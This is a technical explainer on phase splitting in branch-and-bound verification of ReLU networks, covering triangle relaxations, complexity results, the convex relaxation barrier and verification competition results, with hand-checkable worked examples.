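# Splitting ReLU Phases in Neural Network Verification

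## The verification problem and the search that solves it

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in some region. Testing can only sample these inputs, and even the images that differ invisibly from one photograph are far too many to try. Most exact methods concern networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), because such a network computes a piecewise linear function, and each piece is easy to reason about. However, there can be an enormous number of pieces. The usual remedy is a search that picks one neuron, treats the two pieces of its function as separate cases, and splits those cases further only where necessary.

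### The network and the question

A feed-forward ReLU network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. A hidden neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant, its bias. This sum is the neuron's pre-activation value, z. The neuron then applies the ReLU function and outputs its post-activation value, max(0, z), which is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The last layer computes weighted sums and applies no ReLU. Training fixes the weights and biases before verification starts, so the only unknown is the input. Ehlers pointed out in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) that a verifier can treat convolutional layers, which are common in image networks, as weighted sums with shared weights, so they need no separate theory.

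A verification problem consists of a network, an input region and a specification. For an image classifier, the region usually contains every image whose pixel values are all within some ε of a given image's. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the field's annual contest in which ε is 2/255 for small colour photographs, or two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The specification is that the correct class keeps the highest score for every image in the region.

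*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reduces different specifications to one form by adding layers to the network. For example, if the correct class must outscore one rival, a new final neuron computes y, the correct class's score minus the rival's. With many rivals, y is the smallest of these differences, which a few more layers can compute. The specification holds if the minimum of y over the input region is positive, and that minimum is the margin by which it holds. An input in the region with y ≤ 0 is a counterexample.

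A verifier is sound if it never returns "verified" when a counterexample exists and every counterexample it returns is genuine. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either "verified" or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown".

### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has one input x, anywhere in [−1, 1], and three ReLUs.

- Neuron 1 has z₁ = x and output a = max(0, z₁).
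- Neuron 2 has z₂ = x − 0.5 and output b = max(0, z₂).
- Neuron 3 has z₃ = a − b + 0.1 and output h = max(0, z₃).
- The final output is y = 0.7 − h, and the specification is that y is positive.

With a single input, three cases cover everything.

| Input | a | b | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | x | 0 | x + 0.1 |
| 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x | x − 0.5 | 0.6 |

So z₃ rises from 0.1 to 0.6 and stays there. Its true range is [0.1, 0.6], so h equals z₃ and the smallest value of y is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. The specification holds with a margin of 0.1.

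The cases in the table differ in which linear piece each ReLU is on. That piece is called the neuron's phase. A neuron is active when z ≥ 0 and its output is z, and inactive when z ≤ 0 and its output is 0. At z = 0 both phases give an output of 0, so either applies. Neurons 1 and 2 are inactive in the first row, only neuron 2 is inactive in the second, and all three are active in the third. Two phases for each of three neurons give eight combinations, but the three in the table cover every input.

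A verifier cannot build such a table for a network with thousands of inputs. Instead, it computes intermediate bounds for each hidden neuron, a lower bound l and an upper bound u on z that hold for every input in the region. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the phase is certain and the neuron is stable. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. Neurons 1 and 2 are unstable under any valid bounds, because z₁ and z₂ take both signs in the region. Neuron 3 is always active, but a verifier will classify it as unstable unless the computed lower bound on z₃ is at least 0. Whether a neuron is stable therefore depends on how tight the bounds are as well as on the network.

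Bounds can be computed by linear programming or by bound propagation. A linear program (LP) minimises a linear function under linear constraints, and standard solvers handle it efficiently. Bound propagation works without an LP solver, passing linear inequalities backward through the layers until they bound a neuron or the output directly in terms of the input. If every phase is known, the network is linear on the inputs in question and an LP gives the exact minimum of y. If some phases are open, both methods must use a relaxation, a set of convex constraints that allows every value the network can produce and some it cannot. The resulting lower bound on y is valid but may be too low for a proof.

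### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

A verifier could settle any problem by trying every activation pattern, meaning every choice of phases for the unstable neurons. With n unstable neurons there are up to 2ⁿ patterns, and probably no method can always avoid this exponential growth.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and it is NP-complete if, in addition, every other problem in NP translates into it efficiently. Their proof translates 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three conditions to be true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. If a clause has conditions q₁, q₂ and q₃, a single ReLU computes

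1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 when at least one condition is true and 0 when none is. Adding up these values gives the number of satisfied clauses, so asking whether the output can reach the total number of clauses is asking whether the formula has a solution. Further ReLUs force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) identified gaps in the original proof. For example, the proof used the counterexample itself as the certificate without showing that such an input has a short description. The corrected proof instead uses a choice of phase for each neuron, which an LP can check, so the difficulty lies in finding the right phases. If the number of ReLUs is below a fixed limit, the problem is solvable in polynomial time because the number of phase patterns is also limited. The problem becomes NP-hard when the number of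 neurons can grow, even with one hidden layer and one output.

Proving that a specification holds is the complement of finding a counterexample. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) showed in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that it is coNP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. Anyone can check a counterexample by running one input through the network, but a proof that none exists may, as far as anyone knows, have to account for exponentially many cases.

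Unless P = NP, no complete verifier runs in polynomial time on every network and specification. This limit concerns the worst instances, which might be contrived. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, that some networks stay hard to verify on average even after small random changes to every weight and bias. Soltanalian explicitly makes no claim about typical trained networks.

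Verification is easier, at least in theory, when a network has few inputs. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) note that a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces. For fixed d and ℓ, listing all the pieces takes polynomial time, and Froese and colleagues show that no method can do fundamentally better if 3-SAT needs exponential time. This helps little with images, where d runs into the thousands.

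Katz and colleagues worked with networks of 300 ReLUs, which have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of phases. In their experiments, splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often improved the bounds enough to fix the phases of all the others.

### The branch-and-bound loop

Branch and bound is a search that exploits this. It keeps a list of subproblems, initially just the original problem. At each step, it takes one off the list and computes a lower bound on y. If the bound is positive, the subproblem cannot contain a counterexample and the search discards it. Otherwise, it runs the network on some promising inputs, and if one of them gives y ≤ 0, the search stops with a counterexample. If none does, it chooses an unstable neuron and makes two copies of the subproblem, one with the constraint z ≥ 0 and the other with z ≤ 0, and puts both on the list. If the list becomes empty, the specification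 holds.

Every input satisfies at least one of the two constraints, so a split never loses a counterexample. In each copy the chosen ReLU is linear, so the relaxation has one fewer approximation. Since the number of neurons is finite, repeated splitting eventually produces subproblems with no open phases, which an LP can solve exactly. The search only has to determine the sign of the minimum of y, so it can drop a subproblem as soon as its lower bound rises above 0, even if that bound is loose.

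The subproblems form a binary tree, and the running time is roughly the number of nodes times the time needed to bound each one. An LP over the whole network gives tighter bounds than a quick pass of bound propagation, so the search may need fewer nodes, but each node takes longer. The running time also depends on which neuron is split and the order in which the search visits the subproblems. A verifier can also cut the input region in half instead of splitting on a phase. Bunel and colleagues found this very effective on small networks with few inputs, but often inadequate on large networks with many inputs.

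### From Reluplex and Planet to a common framework

Phase splitting came to neural network verification from solvers for logical formulas. Reluplex, the 2017 tool of Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method for linear programs. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the input z and one for the output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from max(0, z). It then repairs these mismatches one at a time. Because a repair can violate another constraint, this process is not guaranteed to end, so Reluplex splits a neuron after repairing it five times.

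The test case was ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, with 45 networks of five inputs each. Given eight simple queries and a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Of four general-purpose logic solvers, two solved two queries each and the others solved none. Harder properties still took a lot of computation. One of them limits the score of the "clear of conflict" advisory when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex proved this property for 41 networks, using about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, and timed out on the remaining four.

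Planet, which Ehlers published the same year, begins by choosing phases. A satisfiability solver assigns them to neurons one at a time, and before each new choice an LP checks whether any input could still fit the phases chosen so far. For neurons that have no phase yet, the LP uses what is now called the triangle relaxation, a tighter approximation than Reluplex's. Both Planet and Reluplex analyse failed combinations of phases to avoid repeating them.

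The two tools seemed to be different methods until 2018, when *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, by Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, described both as branch and bound, which optimisation researchers had used since 1960. In this account, an infeasible relaxation in either tool corresponds to a positive lower bound, and Reluplex's repairs are a search for a counterexample. The tools split neurons in the same way but differ in how they compute bounds and choose the next split. This made their parts interchangeable, and new combinations ran up to almost a hundred times faster than the earlier tools. The 2020 version of the work also covered two more verifiers, ReluVal and Neurify, and added a fast rule for choosing which neuron to split in convolutional networks.

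This is still the dominant design. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools of the 2026 competition combine branch and bound with bound propagation on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers had Anthropic's Claude Code write over two months, also relies on a branch-and-bound solver. SuperSimple, which looks for counterexamples, tries bound propagation once and never splits, proved 544 instances. Splitting does not account for the whole gap, since SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and entered fewer benchmarks. The ACAS Xu problems, some of which originally took days, now have a time limit of 116 seconds each.

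The soundness of these programs is less certain in practice than in theory, because they compute with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error in Reluplex, but acknowledged that this raised confidence in its answers without guaranteeing they were correct. The competition gives 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one. In 2026 the organisers counted one result from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. These counts do not separate rounding errors from ordinary bugs.

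The search still takes a lot of computation. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses six image classifiers whose training was meant to make them provably robust. Its proposer gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions about them, and 2,994 timed out. On the worst of the six networks, one question in seven timed out.

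## What the approximation loses at an undecided ReLU

A relaxation loses precision only at unstable neurons, since the rest of the network is linear. At an unstable neuron, one convex set has to cover both phases, and that set always contains input-output pairs that the neuron cannot produce.

### The triangle

Write v for the output of a neuron whose pre-activation z lies in [l, u], with l < 0 < u. Plotted against z, the output runs flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then climbs to (u, u). A convex set that contains these two segments must also contain every point between them. The smallest such set is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and its sides give three inequalities:

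v ≥ 0,  v ≥ z,  v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two bounds follow the ReLU exactly. The third is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and every point that the approximation allows but the ReLU cannot produce lies between that line and the ReLU.

The vertical gap between the ReLU and the upper edge of the triangle is u(z − l)/(u − l) when z ≤ 0, which grows with z, and −l(u − z)/(u − l) when z ≥ 0, which shrinks with z. The gap is therefore largest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). The triangle has base −l and height u, so its area is −ul/2.

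Both formulas contain the product ul, so both errors are zero when l or u reaches 0. The triangle then becomes a single segment, and the neuron is stable. The greatest error is always smaller than both u and −l. A neuron with the interval [−0.01, 10] therefore has an error of at most 0.01, even though its interval is wide.

Ranking neurons by the area of their triangle relaxation can give a different order from ranking them by its greatest error. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, compare a neuron whose input z ranges over [−2, 18] with one whose input ranges over [−4, 4]. The first triangle has more than twice the area (18 against 8), but its greatest error is slightly smaller (1.8 against 2). The relaxation's false counterexample has z = 8 at the first neuron, where the error is 1, and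 z = 0 at the second, where it is 2, so the narrower neuron accounts for more of the error.

### Which side of the triangle matters

A lower bound on a quantity is the smallest value it takes in the relaxation. If the quantity increases with a neuron's output v, the minimum occurs where v is as low as possible, on the lower sides of the triangle. If the quantity decreases with v, the minimum occurs where v is as high as possible, on the upper side. For an upper bound, the two cases are reversed.

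In the example network, the verifier first needs bounds on z₃ = a − b + 0.1. Neuron 1 has the interval [−1, 1], so its upper side is a ≤ 0.5x + 0.5. Neuron 2 has the interval [−1.5, 0.5], and because z₂ = x − 0.5, its upper side is b ≤ 0.25x + 0.25.

The lower bound on a − b combines the lower sides for a with the upper side for b, which gives

max(0, x) − 0.25x − 0.25.

This is smallest at x = 0, where it equals −0.25. The relaxation has b = 0.25 there, although the true b is 0. The upper bound combines the upper side for a with the lower sides for b. It is largest at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.75. The relaxation has a = 0.75 there, although the true a is 0.5. Adding 0.1 gives the interval [−0.15, 0.85] for z₃, which is twice as wide as the true range, [0.1, 0.6]. Because the computed interval includes negative values, the verifier has to treat neuron 3 as unstable.

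These errors arise because each triangle involves only one neuron's output, while a and b depend on the same x. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give the minimal example of the network max(0, x) − max(0, x), which always outputs 0. On [−1, 1] the triangles allow any output from −0.5 to 0.5, because at x = 0 they allow one copy of the neuron to output 0.5 while the other outputs 0.

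### One line on each side

An LP can use all three inequalities. Bound propagation replaces each output with a single linear expression, so it has room for only one line below the ReLU and one above. The upper line stays the same. The lower one becomes

v ≥ αz, for some slope α between 0 and 1.

The lower line αz is valid for every such α, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. The procedure starts from the quantity to be bounded and replaces each ReLU output that has a positive coefficient with its lower line, and each one that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. It then collects terms and repeats this for the previous layer until only the inputs remain. The minimum of the resulting linear function over a box is easy to compute, since it occurs with each input at one end of its range.

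In the example, this gives a − b ≥ αx − 0.25x − 0.25, whose minimum over [−1, 1] is −0.25 − |α − 0.25|. A slope of 0 yields −0.5 and a slope of 1 yields −1. The best slope, 0.25, yields −0.25, the same as the LP. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in general, the best slopes give the LP's bound if both methods start from the same intermediate bounds. A verifier can search for good slopes by gradient ascent on a graphics processor, and it can stop at any time because every choice gives a sound bound.

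The optimiser can adjust the lower line but not the upper one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Beta-CROWN* that α is a free variable only for unstable neurons whose coefficient is not negative. For unstable neurons with a negative coefficient, l and u fix the line completely. Li, Song and Li conclude that a verifier should choose its splits by the upper-side error alone, since the optimiser already reduces the lower-side error.

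They tested this by scoring each neuron by its coefficient times its error at the false counterexample, once with both sides counted and once with only the upper side. On two networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, counting only the upper side cut the average number of branches from 43,855 to 578 on one and from 976 to 9 on the other, over the problems both versions solved. The results were more mixed against the older splitting rule of Bunel and colleagues. On a third, wider network, the new rule had a slightly lower median (4 branches against 5) but a higher mean (52,884 against 33,533), because it did badly on a few hard problems.

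### How errors grow from layer to layer

Neuron 3 has a triangle only because of the errors at neurons 1 and 2. The triangle's maximum error is 0.1275 on the interval [−0.15, 0.85], but would be zero on the neuron's true range.

The output is y = 0.7 − h, so the lower bound on y depends on the upper side of this triangle, h ≤ 0.85(z₃ + 0.15). At z₃ = 0.85 this allows h = 0.85, which gives a lower bound of −0.15 on y. The specification holds with a margin of 0.1, but the relaxation cannot prove it. The false counterexample has x = 0.5, a = 0.75, b = 0 and h = 0.85, whereas the real network outputs y = 0.1 at x = 0.5. The whole shortfall of 0.25 comes from neuron 1. Neuron 3's triangle adds no error here because z₃ is at the upper end of its interval, where the triangle is exact.

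Looser intermediate bounds would make the result worse. Interval arithmetic computes these bounds with the least computation, by propagating a range for each neuron and ignoring how the neurons depend on one another. From a in [0, 1] and b in [0, 0.5], it gives only the range [−0.4, 1.1] for z₃, which raises neuron 3's greatest error to about 0.29. An LP that uses this range bounds y by about −0.22 instead of −0.15, even though its constraints on neurons 1 and 2 are the same.

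In a deeper network this happens again at every layer. Loose bounds in one layer give larger triangles, which give looser bounds in the next. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, expect the effect to be worst in very deep or recurrent networks. Computing the tightest intervals that triangles allow requires two LPs for every hidden neuron, and a practical network can have millions of neurons. Verifiers therefore usually compute intermediate bounds by bound propagation, even if they use an LP for the output. Xu and colleagues point out that bound propagation may then give tighter output bounds than the LP, reversing their usual ranking, because it can adjust its slopes to tighten the intermediate bounds as well, while the LP takes those bounds as fixed.

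### The same triangle from a phase indicator

Solvers for mixed-integer programs, which are LPs with some variables restricted to whole numbers, can represent a ReLU exactly. The encoding that Bunel and colleagues use adds a phase indicator δ, which is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive:

v ≥ 0,  v ≥ z,  v ≤ uδ,  v ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ = 0, the third constraint forces v to 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If δ = 1, the second and fourth constraints force v = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0.

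Finding whole-number values for all the indicators is hard, so the relaxation lets δ take any value between 0 and 1. Multiplying the third constraint by −l and the fourth by u, both positive, and adding the results cancels the δ terms and leaves (u − l)v ≤ u(z − l), which is the upper side of the triangle. Conversely, every point in the triangle satisfies all four constraints with δ = v/u. The relaxed encoding therefore describes exactly the triangle, and a mixed-integer solver that adds nothing else starts from the same bound as the triangle LP.

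In the false counterexample above, neuron 1 has δ = 0.75, as if it were three-quarters active. A phase split rules out fractional values by fixing δ at 0 or 1.

### The single-neuron barrier

Salman and colleagues proved a limit on how much a better choice of lines or a better solver can narrow the gap. Their framework covers methods that replace each activation function separately with convex constraints on its input and output, over an interval computed by the same kind of relaxation. These include the two-line methods. It also covers methods based on Lagrangian duality, which replace constraints with penalties for violating them. They proved that for ReLU networks none of these methods can give a better bound than the triangle LP with the tightest intermediate bounds that triangles allow, even when a dual method starts from the exact ReLUs instead of a relaxation.

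They then computed this best possible bound on real networks, which took more than 22 CPU-years. One experiment concerned robust error, the share of test images for which the network misclassifies the image itself or some image within ε of it. The networks classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

| Training of the network (ε = 0.1) | Mixed-integer solver | Best triangle bound | Cheaper bound |
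|---|---|---|---|
| On adversarial examples | between 16.25% and 34.37% | at most 61.59% | at most 71.34% |
| To make a relaxation tight | exactly 14.45% | at most 17.24% | at most 18.32% |

On the first network, the best triangle bound is closer to the low-compute bound than to the true value. The solver gives only a range for the true value because some problems reached its one-hour limit. On the second network, the barrier has little effect.

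In another experiment, they took ten images from each dataset and looked for the largest ε at which each image has no counterexample. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the ε that the LP could certify was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the ε at which an attack succeeded. For CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. Some of this gap may arise because the attack can miss counterexamples that exist.

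The theorem shows that no method within the framework can close the gap by using better slopes, better duals or faster LP solvers. It does not apply to methods outside the framework. Salman and colleagues list several of these, including exact verifiers, methods that combine branch and bound with relaxations, and relaxations that treat a ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) shows that the name "single-neuron barrier" is slightly misleading. Its methods still relax one neuron at a time, but their constraints involve the individual inputs whose weighted sum is z. The paper's fast propagation method outperformed the strongest possible method subject to the barrier.

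For example, a network can compute the larger of two numbers x₁ and x₂ in [0, 1] as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). The triangle allows the ReLU to output 0.5 when both inputs are 1, so the upper bound on the result is 1.5 instead of 1. The ReLU's true output never exceeds 1 − x₂, because both inputs are at most 1, and adding this constraint makes the bound exact. The triangle bounds the output using only the difference x₁ − x₂, so it cannot express a constraint that also depends on x₂ itself.

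### What convex relaxations can express exactly

The triangle may give tighter bounds on a different network that computes the same function. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that every piecewise linear function of one variable that is convex, or that only rises or only falls, can be computed by a ReLU network on which the triangle gives exact bounds over every interval.

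Even with two variables, no finite ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂) has exact triangle bounds on every box. To prove this, Baader and colleagues choose a neighbourhood of a point on the line x₁ = x₂ small enough that each ReLU either keeps one phase throughout it or switches exactly on that line. They then show that, in this neighbourhood, a network with a single ReLU can replace the original without making the triangle bounds looser. The only such network that computes the maximum is the one above, whose bound is too high.

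Constraints that link the outputs of several neurons are stronger, but Mao and colleagues proved that they have a barrier too. Suppose a verifier could compute the smallest convex set for an entire layer at once, which is already far more than practical tools can afford. Take an input t in [−1, 1] and a first layer with outputs p = max(0, t + 1) and q = max(0, t). As t increases, the point (p, q) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The later layers compute

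2|p − 1| + 2|q − 0.5|,

which is never less than 1 on this path. But any convex set that contains the path also contains (1, 0.5), the midpoint between its two ends, and there the expression is 0. Constraints on later layers cannot exclude that point, since they have to accept everything that the relaxation of the first layer allows. Multiplying the output weights by a large number makes the error as large as desired.

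Constraints that span several layers remove the barrier only if they span the whole network. If a relaxation covers any fixed fraction of the layers, say 90%, Mao and colleagues separate the two halves of the example by inserting enough layers that merely copy their inputs. A relaxation of the whole network would be exact, but computing it is no easier than the original verification problem. Mao and colleagues have checked all these proofs in the proof assistant Lean.

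They also show that every ReLU network has an equivalent one on which the layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. The construction appends a few neurons that clip the output to its true range. It is impractical because it requires knowing the minimum and maximum of that range, which the verifier is trying to find.

These limits apply to a proof that uses one convex set for the whole input region. Splitting uses several sets and takes the smallest of their bounds, and the union of those sets need not be convex. In the example with p and q, splitting the second neuron gives one subproblem with t ≤ 0 and another with t ≥ 0. Each contains only one straight piece of the path, and neither contains the point (1, 0.5). Even with ordinary triangles for the remaining ReLUs, both subproblems give the exact minimum of 1.

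## What fixing a phase changes in a subproblem

A phase split creates two subproblems, or children, and restricts each to one linear piece of the chosen ReLU's graph. In one child the neuron is inactive, and the point (z, v) lies on the segment from (l, 0) to (0, 0). In the other the neuron is active, and the point lies on the segment from (0, 0) to (u, u). These segments are the two lower sides of the triangle that the parent problem uses, and neither child includes the rest of the triangle.

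### The inactive and the active case

In the inactive child, the neuron's constraints are v = 0 and z ≤ 0. Its output of 0 adds nothing to the next layer's weighted sums, so the neuron drops out of every later layer. In the active child, the constraints are v = z and z ≥ 0. The neuron passes its input on unchanged, so the verifier can replace v with the weighted sum z. In the example network, z₃ = a − b + 0.1 becomes a + 0.1 when neuron 2 is inactive. When neuron 2 is active, b = x − 0.5 and z₃ becomes a − x + 0.6.

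Once a ReLU's phase is fixed, neither subproblem has to approximate that neuron. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Lu and Kumar, 2019) notes that each half of the ReLU graph is already a convex set, so no relaxation is needed. Bunel and colleagues implement this by replacing the neuron's upper pre-activation bound u with 0 in the inactive subproblem and its lower bound l with 0 in the active one. This reduces the triangle relaxation to a line segment with zero error.

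Fixing a ReLU's phase removes its relaxation error completely only because both pieces of the function are linear. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a network's behaviour on two inputs and splits on the difference between the two pre-activations of the same neuron. One child covers positive differences and the other negative ones. But if the first pre-activation exceeds the second by 1, the outputs can differ by anything from 0 to 1, depending on where the two values lie. Each child therefore still needs a triangle relaxation, though a smaller one, and the method is incomplete.

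An ordinary phase split removes only the neuron's own relaxation error. Triangle relaxations in earlier layers may already have made z wrong. An active neuron passes that error on in full, while an inactive one blocks it because its output is 0 for any z.

### An equation and a half-space

Each child gains an equation for v and an inequality for z. The equation makes the neuron's encoding exact. The inequality, called the split constraint, removes the half-space where z has the wrong sign.

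For a neuron in the first layer, z is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the split constraint cuts the input region along a flat surface whose angle depends on the weights. By contrast, halving the range of one input always cuts parallel to two sides of the box.

For a neuron in a deeper layer, the inputs with z ≥ 0 can form a region whose boundary bends, and an LP cannot represent this region exactly if it is nonconvex. The LP instead constrains the relaxed value of z, which can differ from the true value because of the triangle relaxations of earlier neurons. In the example, no input makes z₃ negative, but the triangles of neurons 1 and 2 allow values down to −0.15. The LP for neuron 3's inactive case therefore has feasible points, although no real input belongs to that case.

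The active case needs z ≥ 0 as well as v = z, because v = z alone would allow negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces. An LP can include z ≥ 0 as another constraint, but bound propagation needs an additional technique to use it, which the next section describes.

### Why an LP bound cannot get worse

A child has the same LP constraints as its parent, except that the chosen neuron's z and v must lie on one edge of the triangle instead of anywhere in it. Any values for the inputs, pre-activations and outputs that satisfy the child's constraints therefore also satisfy the parent's. The child minimises y over a subset of the parent's feasible points, so its minimum cannot be lower than the parent's. If the subset is empty, the child contains no counterexample and the search discards it.

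This argument still holds when the intermediate bounds of other neurons are recomputed. Suppose a neuron's interval shrinks from [l, u] to one that still contains 0. The corners of the new triangle lie on the ReLU's graph, so they are inside the old triangle. Since the old triangle is convex, it contains the new one.

Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved a more general version for networks with one hidden layer. For any division of the input region, the worst LP bound over the parts is at least as good as the original bound, provided each part's intermediate bounds are no looser than before. They add that a poor division may bring no improvement.

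Bound propagation does not always share this guarantee. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, warn that tighter intermediate bounds can lead to looser results in CROWN, the propagation method that α,β-CROWN builds on. This happens because CROWN sets the slope α of the lower line v ≥ αz to 1 if u is at least −l, and to 0 otherwise. A neuron with the interval [−2, 1] gets a slope of 0, which gives v ≥ 0. If its interval shrinks to [−0.9, 1], the slope switches to 1, and the line gives only v ≥ −0.9. Both the looser bound and the parent's bound are valid in the child, so a verifier can keep the higher of the two.

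### When a split gains nothing

Fixing a phase cannot worsen the bound, but it may not improve it. Let m be the parent's LP bound, and suppose the LP attains it at a point where the chosen neuron has its correct output, v = max(0, z).

If z ≤ 0 at this point, then z and v lie on the inactive segment. As long as the other intermediate bounds stay the same, the point satisfies all the constraints of the inactive child, so that child's bound is at most m. The previous argument showed that it is also at least m, so it equals m. If z ≥ 0, the same reasoning applies to the active child. Either way, one child has the same false counterexample and the same bound as the parent. The split therefore replaces one subproblem with two, at least one of which is no closer to a proof than the parent was.

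Now suppose the neuron's output is incorrect at the point. Both children then exclude the point, because each requires v = max(0, z). This usually raises both bounds, but an LP can have several minimum points, and the neuron's output might be correct at another one. If one child's bound is still m, the point where that child reaches m is also a minimum point of the parent's LP, and the neuron's output is correct there. So the smaller of the two child bounds rises exactly when every minimum point of the parent's LP violates the chosen ReLU.

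The lower bound on a − b in the example network shows both outcomes. In this test, each child subproblem keeps the other neuron's interval unchanged.

| Split | Bound in the inactive child | Bound in the active child |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 (parent) | −0.25 (parent) |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neuron 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The LP reaches −0.25 only at x = 0, with a = 0 and b = 0.25. Neuron 2 has z₂ = −0.5 there, so its correct output is 0, not 0.25. Splitting neuron 2 excludes this point from both children and makes both of their bounds exact. In the inactive child, b = 0 and a cannot be negative, so the bound is 0. In the active child, a is at least x and b is x − 0.5, so the bound is 0.5.

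Neuron 1 has z₁ = 0 at the same point, and the LP gives it the correct output, 0. Because z₁ = 0 fits either phase, the point remains feasible in both children, and splitting neuron 1 does not improve the bound. This is so although neuron 1 has the larger triangle, with an area and maximum error of 0.5 each, against 0.375 each for the other neuron. The size does not matter here because minimising a − b pushes a down onto the lower sides of neuron 1's triangle, where there is no error.

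The same example shows the two effects of splitting neuron 2 separately. The equations b = 0 and b = x − 0.5 alone give the full improvement, with bounds of 0 and 0.5. If the verifier keeps neuron 2's original triangle and adds only the split constraints, the inactive child stays at −0.25 and the active child reaches 0.125.

Which neuron is worth splitting depends on the quantity the verifier is bounding. In the false counterexample for y, at x = 0.5, neurons 2 and 3 have the correct outputs for their inputs, so splitting either would leave one child with the parent's bound of −0.15. Only splitting neuron 1 can raise the bound on y in both children, although it did not help with the lower bound on a − b.

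Some verifiers keep the other intervals fixed after each split, although they could refresh them. In *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) computed intermediate bounds only once, for the original problem. This made each subproblem's bound looser but let the search visit more subproblems in the same time, and in their experiments it worked better than refreshing the intermediate bounds.

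### How much error one split can remove

Anderson and colleagues also estimated how much a split helps. In a network with one hidden layer, if the relaxation and the real network have the same worst input, the LP's error is at most a sum with one term per neuron. If the minimisation pushes the neuron's output upward, the term is the absolute value of its output weight times the neuron's greatest error, −ul/(u − l). Otherwise the term is zero.

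Splitting a neuron sets l or u to 0 in each child, which removes the neuron's term from the sum and leaves the other terms unchanged. For the lower bound on a − b, only neuron 2 has a nonzero term, 0.375, which overestimates the actual error of 0.25. Splitting neuron 2 makes the sum zero, so the bounds in both children are exact.

This suggests splitting the neuron with the largest term. That choice minimises an upper bound on the error, but splitting a different neuron may reduce the error itself by more. Anderson and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to select a given number of first-layer neurons so that splitting them tightens the LP bound as much as possible. Their proof is a reduction from another NP-hard problem, choosing a given number of sets whose union is as small as possible.

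### Why one child is often easier

The search has to finish both child subproblems, which can differ greatly in difficulty. Often it discards one immediately, while the other remains about as hard as the parent.

One reason is that the two phases affect the output differently. If a neuron's output pulls y down, the inactive child loses that pull altogether and the active child keeps all of it. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, use a small network with this property. Its inputs are x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [0, 1], and its output is

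−max(0, 2x₁) + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The verifier must determine whether the output can fall to −0.5 or below. If the first neuron is inactive, only the second term is left. That term cannot be negative, so the verifier discards this child immediately. It can never discard the active child, because that child contains real counterexamples, such as x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.7, where the output is −0.6.

The position of 0 in the neuron's interval also matters. If the interval is [−0.01, 10], the inactive child covers only inputs for which z is between −0.01 and 0. The active child covers the rest, and the split removes an error of at most 0.01 there, so the search in effect has to solve the parent problem again.

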